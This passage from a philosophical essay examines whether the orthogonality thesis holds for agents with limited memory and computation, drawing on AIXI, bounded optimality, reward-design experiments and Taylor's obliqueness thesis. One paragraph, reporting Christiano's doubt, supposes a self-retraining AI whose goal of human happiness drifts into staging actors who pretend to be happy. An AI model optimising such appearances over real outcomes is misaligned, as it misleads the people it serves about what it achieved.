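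The result does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's reward can depend on the whole history. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out, the result concerns rewards that are Markov over the same states that describe the environment. If we add the direction of the agent's first move to the state, we can reward every later move in that direction. Using several rewards at once would also work, since *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic ways of behaving, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it.

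The extra state takes up a limited agent's memory. Remembering a direction takes only a few bits, but remembering which promises a government has kept could take a great many. So AIXI's ability to take any reward does not show that a small agent could take the same one. But the limit is on what Markov rewards can express, and an agent might be able to do something that we cannot specify with such a reward. For example, a toy car that can only roll north performs the grid task perfectly with no reward or memory, though its goal, if it has one, is presumably to go north rather than to keep to one direction.

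### How AIXI's success depends on its prior

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, the weights it initially gives to possible environments, but that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Armstrong's description of AIXI as more successful at reaching its goals than any other agent, up to a finite constant, is therefore true only in a limited sense. The prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave absurdly.

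Take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\nu$ that acts normally as long as the agent follows the rule, and gives it zero reward for ever once it breaks the rule. They then choose a prior that gives $\nu$ a great deal of weight and an ordinary prior $\xi$ very little:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

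While the agent follows the rule, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so no evidence ever favours one over the other, and their shares stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ respectively. If total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from breaking the rule, or about 0.0099 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With that $\varepsilon$, it will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it will never discover that the threat was empty.

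Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task of predicting a series of bits, such a prior could make AIXI stick to a rule that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. They prove that an AIXI with a bad enough prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, if the measure uses a sensible prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

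Extra exploration helps an agent escape a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that explores enough to escape any bad prior will sometimes have to do things it expects to be disastrous, as Leike and Hutter point out for one such method. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had already acknowledged that no universal agent can in general be self-optimising, where self-optimising roughly means eventually doing as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

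None of this makes intelligence depend on goals, since a dogmatic prior can cripple an agent rewarded for paperclips as easily as one rewarded for justice. But even a sensible prior favors some goals over others, because AIXI has to learn what earns a reward, and its prior makes complex reward functions exponentially less likely than simple ones. If the reward depends on whether the panel of 20 lamps shows a pattern on an arbitrary 128-kilobyte list, AIXI may have to learn about most of the million or so patterns one at a time. This hardly matters with unlimited time, but an agent that lives for a thousand steps would never come close to learning the list.

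The dogmatic AIXI also suggests that "limited" is hard to define. It has infinite computing power and can be given any reward, yet it may never do anything.

### An unlimited designer with a limited budget

Armstrong admits that AIXI is impossible in practice, but he extends his argument to agents that could exist. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI that has goal $G$ and wants to build an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish $G$. The super-agent is intelligent enough to build the most effective one possible. Armstrong concludes that this AI would be a realistic, intelligent agent with goal $G$. It doesn't matter that the super-agent could not exist, because the thought experiment only uses it to find the best design.

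The argument assumes that the best realistic agent for achieving $G$ is highly effective and has $G$ as its own goal. Both assumptions are plausible when the agent is limited only by what our world allows. An agent that has to promote $G$ in many unforeseen circumstances will probably need to know what $G$ is.

If the designer has only one kilobyte, there are finitely many possible machines, so one of them must be at least as good for $G$ as any other, but it need not have $G$ as its goal. In the example of the 20 lamps, suppose $G$ is to show any pattern on the 128-kilobyte list. The designer can choose one wanted pattern and use 20 bits to build a machine that always shows it. This machine achieves $G$ every time but doesn't have $G$ as its goal. If a jammed switch made that pattern impossible, a machine with the whole list would look for another wanted pattern. The small machine could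 do so only if the designer had included alternatives, and a kilobyte has room for a few hundred at most.

A designer who wanted a just society but could build only a thermostat would be in a worse position. Perhaps the best option would be one that keeps a courtroom comfortable.

A designer can have reasons besides limited memory to give an agent a goal different from the designer's own. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms on a 3 × 3 grid. Each row is a corridor, and there is always one worm, at the end of one of the corridors. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The obvious reward is one for eating worms, and Sorg and colleagues also tried adding a reward for doing things the bird had not done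 recently in the same place.

In one experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With eight steps, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and a reward for worms alone worked as well as any other. A bird that could not plan ahead at all moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the extra reward helped a great deal. A bird with the best mixed reward sometimes did as well as one that could plan two steps further but was rewarded only for worms.

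In another experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could not see the worm until it was on the same square, and it could not remember which places it had already checked. A bird rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer than one worm in 100,000 steps, while one that moved at random ate about 600. A designer who cared only about worms eaten would still do best to reward this bird mostly for novelty. The best mixed reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, and with it the bird ate about 7,450 worms. A bird with a better model, which kept track of where the worm might be, ate about 11,530.

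The bird could easily represent the goal of eating worms, but its planning model could not predict where the worms would be. A desire for novelty happened to make up for that. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage of a different goal disappears as an agent's limits are removed. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a way to adjust an agent's reward while it acts, because finding a good one in advance is hard.

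These experiments undermine Armstrong's inference from what the designer wants to what the agent wants. That inference is reasonable when the agent is nearly as capable as the designer, but it gets weaker as the agent becomes more limited. The experiments do not refute the thesis for limited agents, because the bird that cared only about worms was still a possible agent with that goal, even though it was nearly hopeless at achieving it.

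Armstrong adds that anyone who denies his conclusion must believe, for instance, that no pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue $G$, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. These claims are extraordinary when made about efficient agents in general, but much less so when made about agents limited to one kilobyte, which may have no room for $G$.

He also argues using an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. If we attached one to a human-level AI with goal $G$, the AI could ask about the consequences of each possible action and choose the action that best achieved $G$. The combined system would be superintelligent and would still have goal $G$. This is a good reason to think that skill at prediction can serve any goal. But the agent with the goal still has to understand the Oracle's answers well enough to rank them, so an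 Oracle might help a dog find more sticks without enabling it to prefer one constitution to another.

### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's doubt

Yudkowsky asks critics to explain why the orthogonality thesis would hold for unlimited agents but not for limited ones. He notes that we already have formulas for agents that could pursue any goal if they had more computing power than their whole environment. A critic who thinks that only benevolent agents are possible in practice must believe that we can make such a formula efficient for some goals but not for others. Yudkowsky sees "no known reason" to expect that maximisers of worthwhile happiness have limited versions while paperclip maximisers do not.

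Yudkowsky also refers to research on agents that can examine and rewrite themselves without losing their goals. As of early 2017, these agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. For a statement of size 10, that could mean something like $2^{2^{10}}$ steps, or about $10^{308}$. This is far from practical, but every design allowed a free choice of utility function. He expects the computing time to come down. A critic would have to say at what point the choice of goal would disappear as computing time fell, and be ready to revise the answer whenever somebody found a faster method.

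This argument is persuasive against someone who thinks that intelligence leads to benevolence. Counting paperclips is no harder than judging whether a life is happy, and probably a lot easier, so it would be strange if agents could pursue only happiness efficiently. However, it is much easier to explain why small agents could pursue some goals efficiently but not others, because some goals take more memory, regardless of which goals are better.

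According to the Arbital article, which notes that it may be misquoting him, Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some tractable goals can be stable in a powerful AI with limited resources, though he doesn't think this is the most likely outcome. Benevolent goals might not be among the stable ones. One possible reason is that an AI that retrains parts of itself has to check whether the new parts still serve its goal, and it may be able to do this adequately only if the goal is a direct function of its sense data.

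Suppose such an AI wants people to be happy and trains a new module to help it. It can correct the module's predictions using what its cameras later record, but no camera records people's actual happiness. If it trains the module to produce scenes that look happy, the module may learn to produce actors who pretend to be happy. Over many rounds of retraining, the AI might come to care about appearances. An AI whose goal had always been to see smiling faces would not have this problem.

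Christiano's doubt is about powerful systems, and it does not grow steadily stronger as systems get weaker. A thermostat never retrains itself, so it cannot lose its goal in this way. The limited agents at risk would be those that learn, since they too have to correct themselves with whatever signals they can compute. The problem he suggests is also different from the limit on memory, because a goal could fit easily into the AI and still fail to last. If the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents could exist at a given moment, then an agent that has a goal for one afternoon is enough to support it. Yudkowsky would not accept this defence, because he says explicitly that special difficulties in continuing to pursue a goal would count against his thesis.

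### Making an agent stupider

Armstrong's remark that one can always make an agent stupider needs only a short argument. Imagine an agent with a complex goal that thinks of $n$ plans at random, works out how well each would achieve the goal, and carries out the best. Suppose the quality of a random plan is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. All $n$ plans are worse than $x$ with probability $x^n$, so the average quality of the best one is

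$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 1,000 plans, the average is about 0.999. With 10 it is about 0.91, and with one it is 0.5. We can therefore turn an excellent planner into a very poor one by changing only the number of plans in its program, leaving the goal stored in its memory unchanged. Similarly, someone who has just woken up at three in the morning plans badly but still wants the same things for their children.

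One might object that with only one plan to choose from, the goal does nothing. The agent will carry out the plan however bad it is, so its goal is no more part of its decisions than a label inside a thermostat's case. This is a fair objection, but it applies only to the extreme case. An agent that compares two plans uses its goal every time, and its average is 2/3. To make it worse than that, we can have it compare two plans only a fraction $p$ of the time and otherwise pick one at random. Its average is then

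$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{6}$$

With $p = 0.06$, this is 0.51, which is barely better than chance, but the goal still affects what the agent does. If the agent preferred the worse plan, it would do worse than chance and start to look like an agent with the opposite goal.

Another objection is that this agent is quite intelligent, since it can accurately judge how well a plan would work. We can weaken that ability too, for example by making most of its predictions random. The agent would then be bad at both prediction and planning, which is what low intelligence means in Bostrom's sense. It would still know what a just society is and recognise one if it saw one, but it would have very little idea how to bring one about.

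Some ways of making an agent less intelligent also change its goal. To show how many goals are possible, Armstrong suggests adding noise by flipping a few bits or introducing bugs, which he expects to lower the agent's intelligence and give it new goals. The remark about stupidity therefore supports the thesis for limited agents only if the method preserves the goal. One such method is enough, because the thesis requires only that some possible agent has each combination of intelligence and goal, and reducing the agent's search reliably preserves its goal.

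The argument works if "limited" means that an agent performs poorly. An incompetent agent of this design can have any goal that a capable one can, however complex the goal is. For example, an agent could want a just society and be very bad at politics.

The argument fails if "limited" means having little memory. Reducing the planner's number of plans from 1,000 to one saves only the space for the other plans. The planner still contains the full description of its goal and the concepts needed to apply it. To fit the agent into one kilobyte, we would have to delete part of the goal description.

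A shortage of computing time has some of the same effects as a shortage of memory. Considering fewer plans saves time, but the agent has to evaluate at least two of them for its goal to affect its choice. If each evaluation takes a billion steps and the agent must act after a million, it can't finish even one. An agent with the same limit could compare up to 100,000 plans if its goal took ten steps to check.

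## How limited computation favours some goals over others

An agent might be able to store a goal and have the concepts to apply it, but have too little computing time to pursue it well. To pursue a goal, an agent has to search for plans and check whether they would achieve it. The computing time needed for each task varies from goal to goal, so a fixed amount lets an agent pursue some goals much more effectively than others.

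### Checking and searching

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, describes an offer of £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer is 181 and 457. Checking this takes one multiplication, but finding it by trying the primes in order takes 42 divisions.

The goal Yudkowsky describes, making a hash of the whole universe equal zero, is hard both to measure and to achieve. Nobody could record the state of the universe to compute the hash, and nobody knows which actions would make it zero. The hash function he names, SHA-512, turns any input into 512 bits, and a tiny change to the input changes those bits unpredictably.

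A smaller version of this goal is easy to check but still hard to achieve. Suppose a machine's goal is to produce a file whose hash ends in 20 zero bits. It can compute the hash of a file in a fraction of a second, but no known method is much better than trying one file after another, and only about one file in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 will do. A machine with time for 1,000 tries has about one chance in 1,000 of finding one. If the goal is instead a file that itself ends in 20 zero bits, the machine can just write the zeros. Both goals are short and easy to check, but only the first requires a long search.

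This difference would not exist for an ideal maximiser. In 1913, Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force a draw. According to the textbook, two ideal players who cared only about winning would therefore agree a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Chess would be no harder for them than noughts and crosses. A small computer can recognise checkmate almost as easily as three noughts in a row, but it can play only noughts and crosses perfectly.

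### The same machine with two goals

The amount of computation needed to check a plan can have a large effect on the quality of the plan chosen, even when the search is simple. The planner that carries out the best of $n$ random plans achieves an average quality of $n/(n+1)$. Suppose it has 1,000 units of computation for each decision. If checking a plan against its goal takes 1 unit, the planner can compare 1,000 plans, and its average quality is 0.999. If checking takes 100 units, it can compare only 10 plans, and its average quality is 0.909.

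In general, a planner with budget $B$ and a goal that costs $c$ to check averages $B/(B+c)$, as long as $c$ divides evenly into $B$:

| Budget per decision | Average if checking costs 1 | Average if checking costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.9999 |

With a computation budget of 100, the planner can check only one plan against the goal that takes more computation to evaluate, so that goal has no influence on what it does. With a budget of a million, it performs almost equally well whichever goal it has. Studying only powerful planners would therefore hide how much the choice of goal affects the performance of weak ones.

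These averages are ranks among random plans. An average of 0.909 means that the chosen plan typically beats about 91 per cent of them, which may or may not be good enough. A file that comes closer to the desired hash than 99.9 per cent of other files is still useless. If a share $p$ of all plans achieve the goal, the chance that the planner finds at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^{B/c}$$

With 1,000 units of computation and 100 needed to check each plan, random search has about a 65 per cent chance of finding a working plan when one in ten works, but only about a one in 100,000 chance when one in $2^{20}$ does. Real planners can do better than random search when the problem has structure to exploit, as noughts and crosses does. Nobody has found any in the hash, so cleverer search is likely to widen the gap between the two goals.

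### Goals that make deciding cheaper

The structure of a goal also affects how much memory an agent needs to represent it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot with views about 50 independent yes-or-no propositions. These have $2^{50}$ combinations, about a quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs to store a probability and a utility for each one. If it cares about only 20 of the propositions, it needs about a million utilities. If it also values each of the 20 separately, so that the value of a combination is the sum of the separate values, it needs only 40. A robot that wants clean floors and watered plants can add the two values in this way, but one that collects pairs of shoes can't, because the value of a left shoe depends on whether the robot has the matching right one.

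The textbook also suggests that agents might reduce the computation their decisions need by changing what they value. Someone who values obeying orders, or doing what their friends do, can often find the best option with hardly any thought. Habits and intentions may work similarly. Once we have decided to go to the shop, we are motivated to carry on, so we don't have to reconsider at every step.

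It applies the same idea to Ellsberg's paradox, a puzzle about gambling. An urn contains 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet £1,000 on red than on green, but would also rather bet it on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first choice makes sense only if they think the probability of green is below a third, and the second only if they think it is above a third. One possible explanation is that people value known odds for their own sake, and that this saves them the work of estimating unknown ones.

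This account of human motives is speculative, but the general point about computation is sound. However, an agent that saves computation this way ends up with a somewhat different goal. A soldier who comes to value obedience can decide quickly, but his decisions serve his original ends only if his orders do.

### Whether tractability absorbs the difference

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis allows for the computational difficulty of the goal itself, so the planner's poor results with the more computationally demanding goal seem consistent with it. If we paid the planner with the less demanding goal to pursue the more demanding one, it would have to make the same checks with the same budget, so it would also average 0.909. Pursuing the more demanding goal for its own sake therefore makes the planner no worse at achieving it.

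The strong form could still be false, because not every failure can be blamed on the goal. Suppose an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake had to use half its computation to suppress the thought that they are pointless. If checking a plan took 100 units, it would average 0.833, while an agent that made paperclips for pay would still average 0.909. Yudkowsky counts only the difficulty of finding external actions to achieve external goals as part of a goal's own difficulty, so the first agent's lower average would refute the strong form.

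For limited agents, the strong form therefore implies only that an agent's reason for pursuing a goal makes no difference to how well it can pursue it. A small machine may still be better at pursuing some goals than others, and may be unable to pursue most goals at all.

A commenter on an essay by Jessica Taylor, a critic of the strong form, asked why a limited agent's goals must be tractable, since people often want things they cannot achieve. This is a good objection, and it agrees with Armstrong's view that an agent can have an impossible goal. A machine that wants the right hash but has no realistic hope of finding it still has that goal, provided it can recognise success and keeps trying.

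Some goals are harder than others because they need more computation. Whether this threatens the thesis for limited agents depends on what "limited" means. If it refers to capability, and the required level is an average of 0.999, an agent with the harder goal can reach that level with 100,000 units of computation. It just needs a machine 100 times as powerful. If "limited" refers to resources, and the agent has a fixed 1,000 units, it can still have the harder goal, but no planner of this kind can pursue that goal as well as one can pursue the easier goal.

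### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's concept of bounded optimality lets us compare goals on a fixed machine without assuming that the agent plans at random. They start with a personal computer playing chess under tournament rules, where a program that takes too long to find the right move loses on time. They call a rule of behaviour feasible for a machine if the machine can run some program that produces every action on time. Far fewer rules are feasible than computable, because a computable rule only has to produce its answer eventually.

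A bounded-optimal program is the one that does best among all the programs the machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments it might face, and $V$ is the utility it can expect. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results.

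The best program for a hurried machine need not be a shortened version of the best program for a patient one. Russell and Subramanian discuss a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters. In a simple numerical example, it has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is always 8 seconds, the machine should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time and is worth 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth

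$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

because there is a 50 per cent chance that only the quick answer is ready, and a 30 per cent chance that the better one is.

Russell and Subramanian suspect that designs that would find the ideal choice given enough time are often poor starting points for limited agents. If they are right, slowing down a powerful planner shows that a weak agent can have the same goal, but a weak agent with a different design may be able to pursue that goal much better.

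The best program for a goal does not necessarily have that goal. The machine that always shows the same pattern of lamps is an example. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program may or may not represent it.

Bounded optimality does, however, give us a precise version of the strong form for a small machine. Let $\mathcal{G}_U$ be the set of programs on machine $M$ that have the utility function $U$ as their final goal. The strong form then says roughly that, for every tractable $U$,

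$$\max_{l \in \mathcal{G}_U} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \approx \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $V$ measures success by $U$. In words, some program that has the goal does about as well as the best program of any kind.

This is plausible for a large machine. An 800-byte description of the goal takes up less than 0.0001 per cent of a gigabyte of memory. In a machine with one kilobyte, it takes up nearly four-fifths of the memory and leaves little room for the skills needed to achieve the goal. A program without the description could use all the memory for those skills. So this version of the strong form could be almost exactly true of large machines but false of small ones.

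### A measure that rewards wanting reward

We cannot say that two agents are equally intelligent but have different goals without some way of comparing their intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, is the best-known formal candidate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$ and is at most 1.

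The rule that determines the rewards is part of the environment, so the same world appears in the sum many times, once with a reward for making paperclips, once with a reward for destroying them, and so on. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but rejected this because "it limits each agent to just one goal". They also rejected telling the agent its goal in words, because this doesn't work very well with animals such as dogs and cats. A reward signal lets the tester set any task without assuming that the agent understands language.

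The drawback is that an agent with its own goal can score badly no matter how good it is at achieving that goal. Suppose there are only two environments, weighted equally, and each has a left and a right button and lasts ten rounds. In one, pressing left earns 0.1 each time and pressing right earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed.

An agent that presses at random gets 0.5 on average in both environments. An agent that wants reward can press left once and then stick with whichever button gives reward. It gets 1 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, an average of 0.95. An agent that wants to press the left button for its own sake gets 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. It gets everything it wants in both environments, but its score on the measure is the same as the random agent's.

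A brilliant paperclip maximiser would also score poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure wherever reward didn't help it make paperclips. Intelligence and final goals are therefore not independent on this measure, because an agent almost has to want reward to score highly. This does not refute Bostrom, who means something else by "intelligence", but we cannot use the measure as the intelligence axis of his graph.

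The measure also gives some goals more weight than others. If a reward rule makes the description of an environment 20 bits longer, performance in that environment counts about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should give 10 as the next number, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without some such weighting, however, the sum over infinitely many environments would have no definite value, and a different weighting would favour agents good at different tasks.

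A task with a short description can still be hard for a limited agent. An environment that rewards hashes ending in 20 zeros has a fairly short description, but a machine with time for 1,000 tries will usually earn nothing. Even a small lack of memory can matter. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent is rewarded whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it should alternate between up and down. Their basic learning program cannot learn this because its table does not record its previous action, but a version that remembers the last two actions can. Legg and Hutter's formula sets no limit on the agent's computation, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, which nobody could run. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a practical test would have to approximate the measure.

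We could instead score each agent by its own utility function, which would give the left-button agent the maximum score. But the same planner would then count as less intelligent with the goal that takes more computation than with the one that takes less, since it averages 0.909 instead of 0.999. We could correct for this by dividing each score by the best that any program could achieve for that goal on that machine. If the planner were the best possible program for both goals, it would then score 1 with either. However, a perfectly designed thermostat would score 1 too, so we would also have to say how powerful the machine is.

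Which kind of score is correct depends on what equal intelligence means. The planner is equally intelligent with either goal if that means making equally good use of equal machines, but not if it means being equally successful.

### Taylor's argument from consistency

Scoring an agent by its own utility function assumes that it has one. In 2024 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that we cannot assume this of unintelligent agents. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent but do not all converge on the same point. She thinks this makes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis false.

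Her argument begins with the shortcuts that an agent of ordinary intelligence must use because it cannot compute the ideal choice. These shortcuts tend to make its beliefs and preferences inconsistent. A highly intelligent agent will tend to remove the inconsistencies, partly because others could exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, someone can sell it a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, leaving it with the fruit it started with and three pence less. No utility function can describe its preferences, because apples would need both a higher value than cherries and a lower one.

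Taylor concludes that low intelligence fits awkwardly with consistent values and high intelligence with inconsistent ones, which contradicts the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She also thinks the argument casts doubt on the weak form, since very inconsistent values might limit how intelligent an agent can be.

A limited agent could fail to notice a cycle in its preferences. If it stores a separate preference for each pair of options, it has to check the options in groups of three to find the smallest cycles. With 1,000 checks it can examine every group of three among 19 options, but 1,000 options form over 166 million such groups.

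But an agent can have consistent preferences without checking them. If it gives each option a number and always picks the highest, its preferences cannot be circular, however little else it can do. The random planner is consistent in this sense even if it compares only two plans. Taylor's argument shows that we should not expect an arbitrary unintelligent agent to have a utility function, and it is a good argument against treating every simple creature as a slow ideal maximiser. It does not show that no unintelligent agent could have a utility function, as it would have to in order to refute the thesis for limited agents.

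Consistent beliefs are much harder to achieve than consistent preferences. Every limited agent is unsure of some things that follow from what it knows, as Savage's bettor is unsure of a remote digit of pi. But an agent with inconsistent beliefs about how to make paperclips can still rank outcomes consistently by the number of paperclips in them.

Taylor would probably reply that beliefs and values do not separate so neatly. She points out that we can change an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of its choices. The walker thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain, and for him or her taking an umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. A second walker might think the odds of rain are twice as high, making the chance 75 per cent, but care half as much about everything that happens when it rains. For this walker, taking the umbrella is worth 3.125 and leaving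 it is worth 2.5. The ratio is still 5 to 4, so the two walkers will make the same choice. If intelligence changes beliefs, and the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary, it is hard to insist that intelligence does not change values.

Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency. One limitation is that two agents that behave the same way can still work differently inside, and a designer who stores an agent's utilities separately from its probabilities has already decided how to divide them.

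She also argues that some goals add less to an agent's program because they reuse parts of its mind. If the strong form is true, the program should be about as long as the part that makes the agent intelligent plus its goal. But suppose a small robot needs a 600-byte map to get around. The goal of visiting every square on the map might add 20 bytes, whereas the goal of winning at draughts would need a separate description of the board and the rules. If the robot has only one kilobyte of memory, that difference could decide which goal fits. A defender could count the rules of draughts as part of that goal's own difficulty, but then the difficulty of a goal would depend on which agent has it.

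Some commenters on Taylor's essay defended weaker claims. One argued that arbitrarily intelligent agents could have any consistent utility function that fits the real world, provided they developed along the right path. Another disputed her example of logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Taylor had argued that some of these probabilities keep shifting with further thought and don't settle on values that every such reasoner would share. The commenter replied that if the best way to achieve a goal depends on a statement nobody can prove, that uncertainty is part of the goal's difficulty, which the strong form already allows for. This reply is fair when the uncertainty is about means, but not when further thought changes what the agent counts as success.

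Another critic complained that a theory of obliqueness is meaningless unless it specifies the angles. Taylor guessed that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost parallel, but admitted it was unclear what question she was answering. One commenter suggested 60 degrees. Neither figure was measured, so how strongly intelligence affects values remains disputed.

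### Planners and trained policies

Whether an agent's goal is separate from its skill depends heavily on its design. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post about machine learning, contrasts two kinds of system. A model-based planner has a model of the world, a way of searching for plans and a reward function that ranks their consequences. We can replace the reward function and keep the rest. A trained policy maps observations more or less directly to actions. Its skill and its goal are mixed together in the same parameters, and a policy trained for one reward may be very bad at earning another.

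Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 1,000 rooms, and planning its next move takes 1,000 units of computation. If we change its destination from the kitchen to the library, it plans a new route. Alternatively, we could use a million units once to train a policy that stores the right direction from every room to the kitchen. Each move then takes only 1 unit. After about 1,000 moves, the policy has used less computation in total than planning would have, but if we now want the robot to go to the library, it still goes to the kitchen.

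A limited agent may be unable to choose between planning and following a stored policy. A robot limited to 500 units of computation per move cannot plan, but it can follow a policy trained on a larger computer. With four possible directions, each room takes 2 bits, so a policy covering 1,000 rooms takes 250 bytes. A robot with one kilobyte of memory can therefore store policies for four destinations.

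The post argues that this kind of specialisation is normal because full flexibility takes so many resources. An agent that might have to pursue any goal must learn and keep information that is useless for its present one. An agent trained for a single reward can ignore that information, but cannot recover it if the reward changes. The robot trained to reach the kitchen, for example, may never learn where the library is. According to the post, real systems, including human brains, lie somewhere between complete separation and complete specialisation. A comment on *Orthogonality is expensive* places foundation models, large AI models trained on very broad data, there too. It suggests that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which roughly means any goal a human might have.

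Even modest flexibility requires extra computing power. Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program that tries procedures suited to longer and longer deadlines, so that it has a reasonable answer ready whenever time runs out. In their three-procedure example, it outperforms the best program for one particular pattern of deadlines, but only on a machine four times as fast. The program is flexible only about time, since every version of the task ranks the actions in the same way.

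The post originally presented all this as a problem for the orthogonality thesis, but commenters objected that it was attacking a different claim. The thesis says that for every goal $g$ there is some agent $a$ that pursues it:

$$\forall g \;\; \exists a \;\; \text{Pursues}(a, g)$$

It does not say that there is some agent that we could redirect towards any goal:

$$\exists a \;\; \forall g \;\; \text{CanPursue}(a, g)$$

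A thousand robots, each with a policy for reaching a different room, would satisfy the first formula for those rooms even if none could change its destination. The post is about orthogonality "at runtime", which it distinguishes from orthogonality "in design". Its author accepted that a different name would be better and suggested "well factoredness".

The commenters are right about the thesis. Such arguments about possibility are meant to show that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation, which *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes as a very weak claim. A claim this weak can be true even though flexible agents need a lot of computation.

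Specialisation also allows small machines to pursue some goals that seemed hopeless. A large computer could search for a file whose hash ends in 20 zeros and store the answer in a machine with one kilobyte, which could then produce it instantly. Bounded optimality likewise counts only the computation needed to run the program, not the computation needed to find it. But this works only when the answer stays the same. If the file has to begin with today's date, the machine needs a new answer every day. At four bytes per answer, it can store enough for about 250 days, after which it has to search for itself and will nearly always fail. So limited computation favours goals that require solving the same few problems repeatedly.

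A trained policy may not have the goal its designer intended. If a robot was trained to fetch coffee from the kitchen and someone has moved the coffee machine to the library, the robot will still go to the kitchen, much as a rat can keep pressing a lever out of habit after it has come to dislike the food the lever delivers. A planner that wanted coffee would change its route, but on a small machine it might run too slowly to get there. A small machine may therefore be unable to perform a demanding task well and also clearly have the goal.

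Combining policy-following with planning can be better than either alone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that once we have formed an intention, we can usually just follow it unless we receive surprising new information or our basic values change. Similarly, a small robot could follow its policy as long as the coffee machine was where it expected, and stop to plan only when the machine was not there.

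## The view that only limited agents can have arbitrary goals

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis think that only agents of limited capability can have arbitrary goals. They argue that a narrow system pursues whatever goal its makers choose because it cannot question that goal. A coffee-fetching robot, for example, can plan a new route when someone moves the machine, but it cannot consider whether coffee is worth fetching. A generally intelligent agent could question its goal and might give it up. If these critics are right, some areas of Bostrom's graph contain no possible agents at high intelligence, where defenders usually consider the thesis most secure.

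### Two senses of "intelligence"

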